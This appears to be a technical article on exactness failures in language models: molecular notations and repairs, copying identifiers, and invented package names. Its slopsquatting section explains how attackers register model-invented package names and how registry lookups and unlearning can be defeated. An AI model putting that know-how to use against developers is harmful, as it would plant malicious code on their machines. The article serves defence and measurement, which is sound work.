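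A notation that lists atoms and bonds can still be hard for a model to translate. MOL V2000, an older file format, lists both, but GPT-5-mini translated it into SMILES correctly only 15.0% of the time, possibly because its bonds refer to atoms by their position in the list, so the model must count lines to find atom 14. MolJSON writes each atom's label beside the atom.

Familiarity can't explain MolJSON's lead either, since the models had no explicit training on it and it is newer than SELFIES, a notation in which every sequence of symbols gives a valid molecule. GPT-5-mini did badly with SELFIES, and the study suggests this may be partly because SELFIES is uncommon in public data.

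Another possible cause, according to the study, is that a model writing MolJSON can choose its own labels. When translating names, GPT-5 used descriptive labels such as `C_acyl` in about 22% of cases. These labels may help it keep track of the structure, but the study did not test models limited to plain numbers.

### Copying long identifiers

An agent often has to copy a string it could not have guessed, such as an order identifier that it reads in the result of one tool call and writes into the next. Many systems use UUIDs, which are 36-character strings of hexadecimal digits and hyphens. Others use hashes, which are long strings computed from a piece of data. If the agent gets a digit wrong, the result is usually still a well-formed UUID or hash.

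Copying one random string seems to be easy for recent models. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters, with 50 trials at each length. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly but sometimes failed badly on long runs of the same letter. Asked to copy 300 `b`s, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters. The experiment did not include UUIDs or hashes, but these are much more like the random strings. Identifiers padded with many zeros are more like the long runs of one letter.

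A model copying a random string can keep its place by searching the original for the last few characters it wrote and writing whatever comes next there. In a run of identical letters, those characters match almost everywhere. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repetition at a fixed length of 1,000 by repeating a short block of symbols and then flipping some of them at random. All three frontier models they tested copied less accurately when more of the repetition remained.

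Tokenization is probably not the main cause of these failures. In other copying tests, Wen and colleagues chose pairs of symbols that the tokenizers keep as separate tokens, and the models still made many mistakes. They conjecture that the cause is positional encoding, the way a model represents where each token is in the text. To test this, they trained otherwise identical small models with two different encodings. The standard encoding marks a token's place in a single sequence, while theirs marks its line and its place within the line, so that a character and its copy on the next line have matching positions. Both models received the same fine-tuning. In a test at four thousand tokens, longer than any text in the fine-tuning, the largest standard model copied none of the strings and the modified model copied 92.0%. This shows that the encoding matters in those small models, but the explanation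 remains a conjecture for GPT-5.5 and the others, whose encodings the researchers could not change.

If models do rely on matching, they should make more errors copying similar identifiers than copying a single random one. Suppose two order numbers in the same conversation share their first 12 characters. After copying those, a model that matches only the last few characters it wrote could continue from either number, and one of them is the wrong order. None of these experiments tested that case.

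Language models copy long lists of numbers less reliably than short ones. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, asked 11 open-weight models to copy 100, 300 or 500 numbers such as `56745205.12641613782888039275` into Python code. With 100 numbers, 41% of the attempts contained every number exactly. None of the 4,400 attempts with 300 or 500 numbers did. Python can still run a program that adds up an incomplete list, so the error goes unnoticed unless someone compares the numbers with the originals.

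A constant, independent chance of error on each number cannot explain these results. If a model copied each number correctly with probability q, independently of the others, it would copy all N correctly with probability qᴺ. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, made no mistakes in any of its attempts at 100 numbers, about 20,000 numbers in total. With a constant q, nearly all of its attempts at 300 numbers should also have been perfect. None was, and on average they contained 74% of the numbers.

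An output length limit may explain part of the drop. The best attempt at 500 numbers contained only 271, and Haque and colleagues did not have the output lengths to check whether the answers were cut off. However, 45% of the attempts at 300 numbers contained none of the numbers. An output limit would not easily explain that, though a limit that cut off part of the prompt could. Haque and colleagues suggest that models lose their place in long lists and that tokenizers worsen the problem by breaking numbers into many pieces. They did not test either explanation separately.

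A developer can avoid most copying errors by keeping long strings out of the model's output. Haque and colleagues recommend leaving exact copying to ordinary software, for example by storing the numbers in a separate file. An agent's harness could also show the model short labels such as `order 1` and `order 2` and replace them with the real identifiers before each call.

Short labels, however, can make errors harder to detect. If the model writes `order 2` instead of `order 1`, the lookup succeeds and doesn't reveal the mistake. A UUID with a wrong digit almost never belongs to another order, so the lookup fails and exposes the error.

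## Formats and repairs that make every molecular string valid

When a parser rejects a SMILES string, it exposes an error, as a failed lookup does for a UUID, but chemists have mostly treated invalid strings as a defect to remove. Some have designed notations in which every string represents a valid molecule, and others repair invalid strings after a model has written them. Both approaches lead the parser to accept strings it would otherwise have rejected, even if they represent the wrong molecule.

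### How SELFIES prevents invalid strings

SELFIES writes a molecule as a sequence of symbols in square brackets, so ethanol is `[C][C][O]`. A program called a decoder reads the symbols from left to right and turns them into SMILES. Lo, Pollice and colleagues (2023), in *Recent advances in the self-referencing embedded strings (SELFIES) library*, describe its rules. The decoder has a table of how many bonds each kind of atom may form: four for carbon, three for nitrogen, two for oxygen and one for fluorine. As it adds atoms, it keeps track of how many more bonds the latest one can take. It then sets the order of the next bond (1 for single, 2 for double, 3 for triple) to

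min(order requested, bonds the last atom has left, bonds the new atom can form)

The SMILES string `CO=C` is invalid because its oxygen has three bonds. The corresponding SELFIES string is `[C][O][=C]`. The decoder joins the oxygen to the first carbon with a single bond, so the oxygen can form only one more. The symbol `[=C]` specifies a double bond, but the decoder uses the minimum of the specified bond order (2), the oxygen's remaining capacity (1) and the new carbon's capacity (4), so it forms a single bond. The result is `COC`, dimethyl ether.

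If the last atom has no bonds left, the decoder stops and ignores the remaining symbols. For example, it turns `[C][F][C][C]` into `CF`, dropping the last two carbons.

SELFIES also has no parentheses or ring digits that a model could leave unmatched. After a branch symbol, the decoder reads the next symbol as a number, which sets the length of the branch. After a ring symbol, the number is how many atoms back the ring closes. If the atom at either end of the ring bond cannot form another bond, the decoder leaves the ring open.

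This makes the meaning of a symbol depend on what comes before it. Acetic acid is `[O][C][=Branch1][C][=O][C]`, where the second `[C]` gives the length of the branch and the third is a carbon atom. If a model leaves out `[=Branch1]`, the decoder reads the second `[C]` as an atom and drops the third, because the oxygen before it can't form another bond. The result is `OCC=O`, or glycolaldehyde, a valid molecule with the same formula as acetic acid, so neither a validator nor a formula check would catch the error.

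The guarantee has some gaps. Lo and colleagues point out that the default table cannot represent perchloric acid, whose chlorine forms seven bonds, and that it allows up to eight bonds for unlisted elements such as silicon, which may be too many. Users can change the table. Nogueira, Sharma and colleagues trained a model to produce unusual SELFIES strings and found some that version 2.1.1 of the library turns into invalid SMILES (*Fuzz Testing Molecular Representation Using Deep Variational Anomaly Generation*, 2025).

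A language model can also write something that isn't SELFIES. *BioMatrix* (2026) trained models on SELFIES and SMILES with the same recipe. On two benchmarks, 99.5% to 99.9% of the SELFIES outputs were valid, compared with 95.1% to 99.4% of the SMILES outputs. The models' writing, rather than the notation, caused the remaining SELFIES failures.

### Skinnider's experiments

In *Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models*, Skinnider (2024) tested whether preventing invalid strings improves the molecules a model generates. The main experiment used ten random samples of 100,000 molecules each from ChEMBL, a database of molecules with known biological activity. For each sample, Skinnider trained one small model on the molecules in SMILES and another on the same molecules in SELFIES, then drew 500,000 strings from each model.

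On average, 90.2% of the SMILES strings were valid, compared with 100% of the SELFIES strings. But after Skinnider discarded the invalid strings and any copies of training molecules, the SMILES models' molecules resembled the training set more closely than the SELFIES models' did. The main measure was the Fréchet ChemNet distance, which compares how two sets of molecules activate a neural network trained to predict biological effects.

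The result held for training sets of 30,000 and 300,000 molecules, for a second database, for more and less varied molecules, and for another model design. The advantage of SMILES was larger for models that wrote more invalid strings.

To find out why, Skinnider drew 10 million SMILES strings from each model and compared their likelihoods, the probabilities that the model gives to whole strings. Invalid strings in all six classes of error had lower likelihoods than valid ones. They also tended to be longer, which by itself lowers the likelihood, but the difference remained after averaging over the characters in each string. Discarding invalid strings therefore also removes many of the model's least likely outputs.

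This was only a correlation, so Skinnider changed the SELFIES decoder without changing the models. One version let carbon form five bonds, and another removed almost all limits on bonds. Skinnider then discarded the molecules that RDKit rejected for breaking the usual rules. With the normal decoder, the same faulty strings would have become valid molecules and stayed in the set.

Allowing five bonds brought the molecules closer to the training set, and removing the limits brought them closer still. The models and their strings were the same, so the improvement must have come from discarding faulty strings instead of correcting them. SMILES models still did better in most comparisons, so correcting faulty strings explains only part of the gap between the notations.

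The normal decoder also produced too few aromatic rings and too many aliphatic (non-aromatic) ones. The strings that needed correction accounted for much of this bias. An example with toluene, a benzene ring with a methyl group, shows how a correction can destroy an aromatic ring. In SMILES, toluene can be written as

`C1=CC=C(C)C=C1`

Suppose that a model puts the last double bond one place too early:

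`C1=CC=C(C)=CC1`

The carbon that holds the methyl group now has five bonds, so RDKit rejects the string. If a model makes the same mistake in SELFIES, the decoder lowers the misplaced double bond to a single one:

`C1=CC=C(C)CC1`

This molecule is valid, but its ring has only two double bonds and is no longer aromatic.

The bias also made SELFIES models worse at finding new molecules. Skinnider trained models on 100,000 molecules from GDB-13 and sampled 100 million strings from each model. GDB-13 lists about 975 million drug-like molecules with up to 13 atoms other than hydrogen. The SELFIES models generated more valid molecules, but many were not in GDB-13. The SMILES models found a larger share of the list.

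SELFIES saves little time by removing the need to check strings, so this is a weak argument for using it. RDKit took only about seven and a half minutes to check a million SMILES strings on a single processor.

These were small, specialised models that learned chemistry from scratch. Most were LSTMs, an older design than the transformers behind current chatbots, though a small transformer gave the same result. The models were not given a description of the molecule to produce. Skinnider measured how closely a whole set of molecules resembled the training data, not whether any one string was the molecule requested.

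### Later comparisons of notations

In a later study, *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking. They trained models with 32 million parameters on molecules from PubChem and measured the same distance. SAFE, the third notation in the table, writes a molecule as a series of fragments.

| Notation | Valid | Fréchet ChemNet distance |
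|---|---|---|
| SMILES | 96.1% | 5.12 |
| SELFIES | 99.4% | 2.43 |
| SAFE | 94.7% | 2.93 |

SELFIES did best here, but validity is unlikely to be the reason. SAFE had the lowest validity rate of the three and still scored far better than SMILES. A smaller SMILES model, with 5 million parameters, also scored 2.84 with only 90.1% of its strings valid. Balaji and colleagues did not change the SELFIES decoder's limits, so their results do not test Skinnider's explanation. They still recommend SMILES, because it gave the best predictions of unseen molecules and the highest scores when they trained the models further to design molecules with chosen properties.

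Other comparisons found little difference in quality between notations. In the University of Jena's *Comparative Analysis of Chemical Structure String Representations for Neural Machine Translation*, specialised models translated between IUPAC names and SMILES, SELFIES or DeepSMILES, a variant of SMILES with simpler rules for branches and rings. SMILES did slightly better than the other two, with 99.3% exact matches.

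In *Transformer-based molecular fragment prediction using SMILES and DeepSMILES representations*, models that had to predict a piece of a molecule gave more valid answers with DeepSMILES, without a loss of quality. With DeepSMILES, 54.2% of answers were valid, compared with 43.5% for SMILES. The valid answers had almost the same average similarity to the reference, 0.66 for DeepSMILES and 0.67 for SMILES. If invalid answers count as zero, the averages are about 0.36 and 0.29, so DeepSMILES did better overall. A likely reason is that DeepSMILES makes a correct string easier to write, whereas the SELFIES decoder changes a faulty string into some other molecule.

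SELFIES has the further disadvantage for general-purpose models that it is rare in public data. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* gave GPT-4 ten examples and asked it to write molecules from descriptions. With SMILES, 89.9% of its answers were valid and 28.0% matched the target exactly. With SELFIES, all the answers were valid after a program deleted any symbols outside the SELFIES alphabet, but only 17.9% matched exactly.

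### Repairing invalid SMILES strings

A developer who prefers SMILES can repair the strings that a parser rejects. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* compared two ways to do this, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. About half of each model's invalid strings had unmatched parentheses, and about 22% had atoms with too many bonds.

In the first method, a language model receives the description and the invalid string and writes a new string. RDKit checks it, and the process repeats until a string passes or the attempts run out. When GPT-3.5 repaired its own strings, the validity rate rose from 0.887 to 0.967, but the share of exact matches rose only from 0.139 to 0.141. Out of 1,000 descriptions, the repair produced 80 more valid strings, but only about two of them were correct. The other 78 were still wrong, and a validity check could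 no longer detect them.

The second method, SmiSelf, follows fixed rules. It reads the invalid SMILES string with a parser that tolerates errors, converts the result to SELFIES, and decodes that back into SMILES. The paper demonstrates it with this string:

`CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1=C(=O)O)`

The parser skips the closing parenthesis at the end, which has no partner. The SELFIES decoder then lowers the double bond after the ring to a single one, because the ring carbon has only one bond left. The repaired string is aspirin:

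`CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O`

SmiSelf makes every string valid, but it rarely recovers the target. The table converts the study's rates into counts per 1,000 descriptions.

| Model | Repair | Correct | Valid but wrong | Rejected | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 139 | 748 | 113 | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 | By GPT-3.5 | 141 | 826 | 33 | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 | SmiSelf | 141 | 859 | 0 | 86% |
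| GPT-4 | None | 280 | 619 | 101 | 69% |
| GPT-4 | By GPT-3.5 | 280 | 701 | 19 | 71% |
| GPT-4 | SmiSelf | 282 | 718 | 0 | 72% |

A repair that misses the exact target might still come close. The study measured similarity with molecular fingerprints, which record the small groups of atoms in a molecule, so that identical fingerprints score 1. After SmiSelf repaired GPT-3.5's strings, the average fell only from 0.624 to 0.602. But the first average covers only the 887 strings that were valid to begin with, and the second also includes the 113 repaired ones. The average for the repaired strings alone must be

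(1.000 × 0.602 − 0.887 × 0.624) / 0.113 ≈ 0.43

The same calculation gives about 0.33 for the strings that GPT-3.5 repaired. For GPT-4's strings, it gives 0.53 for those that SmiSelf repaired and 0.74 for those that needed no repair. The repaired molecules were further from their targets than the others, but SmiSelf's fixed rules kept them closer than GPT-3.5 did.

This fits Skinnider's finding that invalid strings tend to be a model's poorer outputs, but it is weaker evidence than the decoder experiment because the repair may have moved some strings further from the target.

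Fixed rules also cannot identify which part of an invalid string is wrong. `CO=C` is one character away from `COC` (dimethyl ether), `CC=C` (propene) and `CN=C` (an imine, with a carbon-nitrogen double bond). A chemist who knew the request could choose among them, but SELFIES always gives `COC` because its decoder has no access to the request.

### When a repair is useful

Repair works much better when a request has many acceptable answers. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* also asked GPT-3.5 for 100 new acrylates, a family of molecules used to make plastics. Only 23 of its strings were valid, and 19 of those were acrylates. SmiSelf repaired the other 77, which yielded 64 more acrylates and brought the total to 83. About 83% of the repaired strings were in the right family, the same share as among the strings that were valid from the start.

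A trained model can also repair invalid strings while largely preserving the overall properties of a set of molecules. In *ChemFixer*, Park, Song and Lee (2025) collected invalid strings from a generator that was learning to reproduce molecules, and trained a second model to turn each string back into the molecule the generator had been given. The second model repaired between 46% and 72% of the invalid strings from six generators. The Fréchet ChemNet distance became only slightly worse. For one generator, it rose from 0.498 to 0.513.

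The value of such a repair depends on what the user wanted. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, the repair replaced a carbon atom in a known compound with sulfur. They present the new molecule as a possible drug candidate, and a program that predicts which proteins a molecule binds to ranked the same two proteins highest for both molecules. For a chemist who needed the original compound, the substitution would be a silent error.

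The cost of repair is the loss of a warning. Take the earlier example in which a model writes a share w = 0.20 of its strings wrong and a check catches a share c = 0.5 of those. Out of 1,000 strings, 900 pass, and 100 of them (11%) are wrong. Now suppose that a program replaces each of the 100 rejected strings with a valid one, and that a share r of the replacements are correct. All 1,000 strings pass, and the wrong share is

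w(1 − c) + wc(1 − r) = w(1 − cr)

If every replacement is wrong, r is 0 and the error rate returns to w, or 20%. The check still finds half of the errors, but the wrong replacements then pass it. If every replacement is correct, the rate is 10%.

Repair gives a lower error rate than discarding only if

r > (1 − w) / (1 − wc)

The right-hand side is the share of correct strings among those that passed without repair, about 89% in this example. So repaired strings have to be correct more often than the strings that were valid to begin with. When GPT-3.5's strings were repaired, about 2 of the 80 newly valid ones were correct (2.5%), compared with 139 of the original 887 (16%). For the acrylates, the two shares were about equal, so repair supplied many more molecules without raising the error rate.

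A developer can repair strings and still keep a record of which ones had errors. SmiSelf changes only strings that a parser has rejected, so a harness can label each repaired string and send it for closer checking. The SELFIES decoder corrects strings without reporting an error, but a program can detect many of these corrections by decoding each string twice, once normally and once with the bond limits removed, as Skinnider did. If RDKit rejects the second version, the normal decoder must have changed something. In the acetic acid example, the second version is `OCC=OC`, which RDKit would reject because one oxygen has three bonds, revealing an error that both the validator and the formula check had missed.

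## Invented package names

Researchers use the term "package hallucination" for a model's reference to a package that does not exist. Detecting one requires looking up the name in a package registry, whereas RDKit can check whether a SMILES string is valid from the string alone.

### How an invented name reaches a registry

A Python program uses other people's code through a line such as `import requests`. When the program runs, Python looks for a module called `requests` only among its standard modules and the packages already on the computer, and stops with an error if it finds none. To install a missing package, a developer or a coding agent runs `pip install requests`. The installer, `pip`, looks up exactly that name on PyPI and downloads the package, along with any other packages it needs. JavaScript programmers do the same with `npm install` and the npm registry.

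If a model invents a package name that nobody has registered on PyPI, `pip` stops with a visible error that does little harm. Once somebody registers the name, the same command installs the new package without an error, even though the model and the installer have not changed. The package's code can then run on the developer's computer, either during installation or when the program imports it.

Slopsquatting exploits this change. The term came out of a conversation in April 2025 between Nesbitt, who writes about package registries, and Seth Larson, a security specialist for Python. They were discussing registries' logs of requests for packages that do not exist. A registry could use these logs to protect the names that people try to install, but an attacker could use them to find the names most worth registering.

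### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of invented package names in *We Have a Package for You!*. They gave coding questions to 16 models released up to mid-2024 and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

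*Package Hallucinations* (2025), a shorter account of the same study, explains how the researchers found the names. They searched each answer for install commands, asked the model which packages its code needed, and asked which packages would help with the task. They then compared every name with the registry's list.

An invented name is useful to an attacker only if models write it again. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated prompts that had produced invented names, about 60% of the names appeared again at least once in ten attempts. Nesbitt quotes 43% as the share that recurred consistently. This fits how models generate text, since the same prompt makes the same names likely each time.

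### Rates for newer models

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Earlier versions of the paper gave error rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and a list of 127 names that all five models had invented. Version 4, from November 2026, replaces those figures with the ones below, though people still quote the old ones. A mention is one reference to a package, and an answer can contain several.

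| Model | Invented, share of mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented names per mention. Its rate per answer is the lowest because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. About 3.1% of its answers with code contained an invented name.

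These rates are close to those of the commercial models of 2024, of which GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest, at 3.59%. DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, now does about as well as the commercial models. Small differences between the two studies mean little, however, because Churilov took names only from the install commands and import lines in each answer and did not ask the models follow-up questions. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would lower their rates. The models also answered without searching the web or a registry, which many coding agents can do.

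All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These names are under 5% of the 2,282 different names in the study, but they account for 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered one of them could therefore reach users of several companies' models.

Attackers cannot register some of the 104 names. One is `@ember/service`, a module inside the main package of Ember, a framework for web applications. Only the Ember organisation can publish under the prefix `@ember`. The name is correct in import lines, but models also put it into install commands, as if it were a separate package. Churilov suggests that models share such errors because they train on much of the same public text and overextend the same naming conventions. More than half of the shared names are one character away from the name of a real package.

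### Correct code counted as an error

Churilov's corrections show that a checker can easily mistake a real package for an invented one. Some Python packages, like `pyserial`, have a different name from the module that programs import. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) gives another example, `import cv2`, which loads a module from the package `opencv-python`. A checker that searches PyPI for the module's name instead of the package's may report an error in a working program.

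The earlier versions of Churilov's paper made this mistake. They reported 7,955 invented mentions across the five models. Version 4 removes 1,592 of these, or a fifth. Of those removed, 906 were import lines for real packages, 305 were strings no registry would accept as a name, and 299 were names of packages that already existed when the model named them but were missing from the old lists Churilov had used. Of the PyPI names that had seemed common to all five models, 26 came only from correct import lines.

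To avoid the mistake, version 4 looks up each imported module in a table that maps modules to packages, and the import is correct if the package exists. But a name that appears even once in an install command remains a candidate, because the installer fetches whatever has exactly that name. Each remaining name must then be missing from the live registry according to two separate sources, in two rounds of checks at least 12 hours apart.

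The table covers only about 1,157 common modules, so the count still includes some correct imports of rarer ones. Churilov also read only the first package in each `pip install` command, and would have missed invented names later in the line.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found another source of false alarms. Modules such as `os`, `math` and `json` come with Python, so PyPI does not list them. Counting them as inventions raised the measured rate for a group of small models from 24.7% to 32.3%. This problem did not affect Churilov's results because none of the candidate names was a standard module.

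### Smaller models

Djire and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. They asked each model to list useful packages for 4,000 tasks in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. The share of invented names ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for the smallest Qwen model. In each of the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower than the smaller model's.

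Together with DeepSeek V3.2's result, this suggests that a model's size now matters more than whether its weights are public. The comparison is rough because models tend to name more packages when asked for a list than when asked for code. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, listed about ten packages per task.

Models make many more errors with package names when the prompt already contains an invented one. Djire and colleagues found that putting fabricated names into prompts raised error rates by up to 45 percentage points, and the rates for Ruby reached 81% to 95%. Raj and Sahu tested models that run on a user's own computer and found error rates of 0% to 10% on routine tasks but 40% to 73% on prompts designed to trigger errors. A developer who half remembers a package's name may therefore get code that looks correct but uses a package that does not exist.

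### Rust

Rust programmers call their packages crates. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, gave 2,794 Rust tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. Of the 48,494 crate references in the resulting code, 22.23% did not match a real crate. The rate ranged from 16.2% for Gemini to 26.9% for Claude.

In 45.47% of these errors, the model treated part of an existing library as a separate crate rather than inventing a package. For example, Rust's standard library has a type called `HashMap` in the module `std::collections`, which a program normally imports with `use std::collections::HashMap;`. If the model leaves out that line and writes `HashMap::new()`, the checker treats `HashMap` as the name of a crate. Without such cases, the rate would be about 12%.

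Even that may be too high. Five of the ten most frequent names that Zheng and colleagues list are standard Rust types with a stray `t` in front. The `t` looks like it was left over from a tab character that some program misread. If so, the error arose in the extraction, not in the model's code.

Naming a crate in Rust code also does not download it. The developer must first add the crate to a separate file, `Cargo.toml`. Until then, a wrong name only stops the program from compiling. Once the crate is in that file, the risk is at least as great as in Python, because building the program can run the crate's code before the program starts.

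Unlike Djire and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues found no benefit from model size. Qwen2.5-Coder had an error rate of 20.4% with half a billion parameters and 20.1% with 32 billion. The type of error they counted may explain this. A larger model may have learned more packages and still leave out a `use` line as often as a small one.

### Names that somebody later registered

In November 2026, Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) had become real packages since April. The 25 included 22 packages with files that Churilov did not inspect, one empty package, and one placeholder that its publisher described as a reservation. Researchers and defenders also register names to keep them from attackers, so a registration alone does not show bad intent.

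The remaining name belongs to a documented malware package. In April 2026, at least one of the five models referred to an npm package that did not exist, and somebody later registered the name. By November, npm had replaced the package with its placeholder for packages removed for security reasons, and a public database of malicious packages had added an entry for it. This sequence comes from Churilov's own records, and the paper withholds the name. The sequence fits slopsquatting, but it does not prove that the attacker got the name from a model, and Churilov gives no count of victims.

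The models also recommended at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages, which npm or PyPI had removed before the study. These names are natural targets for another attack because the models still recommended them after the removal.

The accidental release of a list of invented names let Churilov test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. The list, which contained the names common to all five models, became public on 30 April 2026, a day after Churilov had sent it to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. Over the next six months, somebody registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in both groups. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect, since it could reliably have detected only a rise to about 10%.

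The number of people who would install such a package is harder to establish. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an experiment in which the security researcher Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions. In January 2024, Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that the models had repeatedly invented, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated mirrors and scanners also download packages, so this is not a count of people who followed a model's advice, but it does show that a name with no product behind it can attract many downloads.

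### Changing what the model writes

Retrieval gives the model real package names to choose from. Before the model answers, a program searches a list of packages for descriptions that match the task and adds the closest matches to the prompt. In tests by Djire and colleagues, retrieval cut the average rate of invented names from 22.2% to 11.5% in Python, from 35.1% to 11.7% in Ruby and from 38.2% to 13.3% in Rust, but raised it from 23.4% to 36.1% in JavaScript. They suspect that the npm index or the search settings caused the increase, so a developer should test retrieval on each registry before relying on it.

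Retrieval helped much less in Zheng and colleagues' Rust study, where it changed the error rates of three models by between −1.9 and +0.3 percentage points. Their models had to write code, whereas those of Djire and colleagues only had to list packages, which a model can do by copying the names it has just received. Retrieval also cannot do much to prevent a missing `use` line.

Another simple method is to have the model review its own answer, which lowered the rates in Zheng and colleagues' study by two to three points. In Spracklen and colleagues' 2024 tests, ChatGPT and DeepSeek identified their own invented names with about 80% accuracy. Small models are less reliable reviewers, and each review adds another round of generation.

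A developer can change the model itself instead of adding steps to every request. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with 50 prompts that often led a model to invent packages, and sorted the package names in its answers into real and invented ones. They then calculated which parts of the network most affected the model's preference for the invented names, and added small trainable matrices to the top five. The training made the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while penalising changes to the model's behaviour on other prompts.

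On new prompts of the same difficult kind, the average rate for three models fell from 44.2% to 15.3%. The rate fell less on tasks that Liu and colleagues had not trained for, from 33.4% to 22.0% in install commands and from 26.2% to 22.8% in full programs. They suggest that the edit affects code less because the model brings in packages indirectly, through import lines.

*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method called adaptive unlearning. The model writes answers, and a program looks up each package name in a saved copy of PyPI's list. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in real names, lowers that of the tokens in invented names, and keeps all other tokens close to their original probabilities. Once a prompt no longer produces invented names, the model rewords it and the process continues. In a model with 7 billion parameters,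 the rate of invented names fell from 21.2% to 2.6%.

For that result, the researchers trained on 20 prompts chosen for producing many invented package names, then tested on two new versions of each. The test therefore shows that the effect persists when the prompts are reworded, but it provides little evidence about unrelated tasks.

The table compares the defences. The before and after rates can be compared within a row but not between studies, which used different prompts and models.

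| Defence | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (Djire and colleagues) | 29.7% | 18.1% | A package index, and a search and longer prompt for each request |
| Self-review (Djire and colleagues) | 29.7% | 25.6% | Up to five further rounds of generation |
| Always taking the most likely token (Djire and colleagues) | 29.7% | 25.6% | Less varied answers |
| Model editing (Liu and colleagues) | 44.2% | 15.3% | Under two minutes of computation and 731 KB of storage per model |
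| Unlearning, 7B model (Spracklen and colleagues) | 21.2% | 2.6% | Retraining all parameters; coding score up 1.6 points |
| Unlearning, 16B model (Spracklen and colleagues) | 27.8% | 6.1% | Retraining all parameters; coding score down 4.2 points |

A low rate of invented names can also mean that a defence has broken the model. When Liu and colleagues applied an older editing method called ROME to Llama 3.1 and asked for install commands, the rate fell to zero because the model no longer named any packages at all. They therefore also report the share of answers that contain at least one real package. With their own method, this share rose slightly on new prompts, from 80.5% to 82.3%. But this measure counts any real package as a success, even one unrelated to the task.

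### Why a registry lookup is not enough

Looking up every package name before installing it takes one quick request per name and works with any model, but it repeats a check that the installer already makes. For an unregistered name, the lookup only reports the error sooner, since `pip` would have failed anyway. It gives no protection once an attacker has registered the name, because both the lookup and the installation then succeed.

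Suppose that 4% of the packages a model names are inventions and that somebody has registered 1.1% of those, as in Churilov's study. The lookup catches the other 98.9%. By the formula for the error left after a check, the share of invented names among those that pass is

0.04 × 0.011 / (1 − 0.04 × 0.989) ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,200. By this measure the lookup looks excellent, but the errors it removes are the ones that were already loud. The calculation also treats registrations as random. An attacker would choose the names that models write most often, so the risk for each installation could be much higher.

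Spracklen makes the same point in Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*: after an attacker publishes a malicious package, "that package is on the master list". Any defence that relies on such a list has the same weakness. Retrieval can suggest the attacker's package to the model, and *PackMonitor* (2026), which intervenes while the model is writing the name, also needs a list of acceptable names. Spracklen and colleagues warn that unlearning could even backfire if an attacker registers an invented name before training starts, because the program would label the name as real and the training would make the model more likely to recommend it. Nothing in the process would reveal the mistake, so they advise using a copy of the registry that someone has checked for such packages.

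A better check needs information that an attacker cannot easily supply. Raj and Sahu follow the lookup with a classifier that uses ten features of the name and the package's PyPI entry. This could catch a careless attacker, but *Package Hallucinations* points out that a more determined one can write convincing documentation and set up a matching code repository.

A package's age is harder to fake. When Liu and colleagues measured error rates, they counted a package as real only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. A harness could apply the same rule before installing anything. A model cannot have learned about a package first released after its cutoff, so if it writes such a name from memory, either the match is a coincidence or an attacker has registered a name that models invent. The rule would have stopped all 25 names in Churilov's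 study that became real packages after the models wrote them. It would not stop a package that an attacker registered before the cutoff, and it would wrongly reject a new package that an agent found through a search.

The strictest option is to install only packages that people have reviewed. Many companies already run internal registries for this purpose. Reviews take time, developers have to wait whenever they need a new package, and the protection depends on how good the review is. Even then, a model can choose an approved package that does a different job, or call a function that the package does not have.

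## Invented functions and parameters, and what compilers catch

Models invent functions and parameters as well as package names. How soon anyone notices depends heavily on the programming language. Some languages check every such name before the program starts, while others may run the faulty line without reporting an error.

The table sorts these errors into four classes. The examples come from *DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026), *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) and Miranda-Pena and colleagues.

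| Class | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
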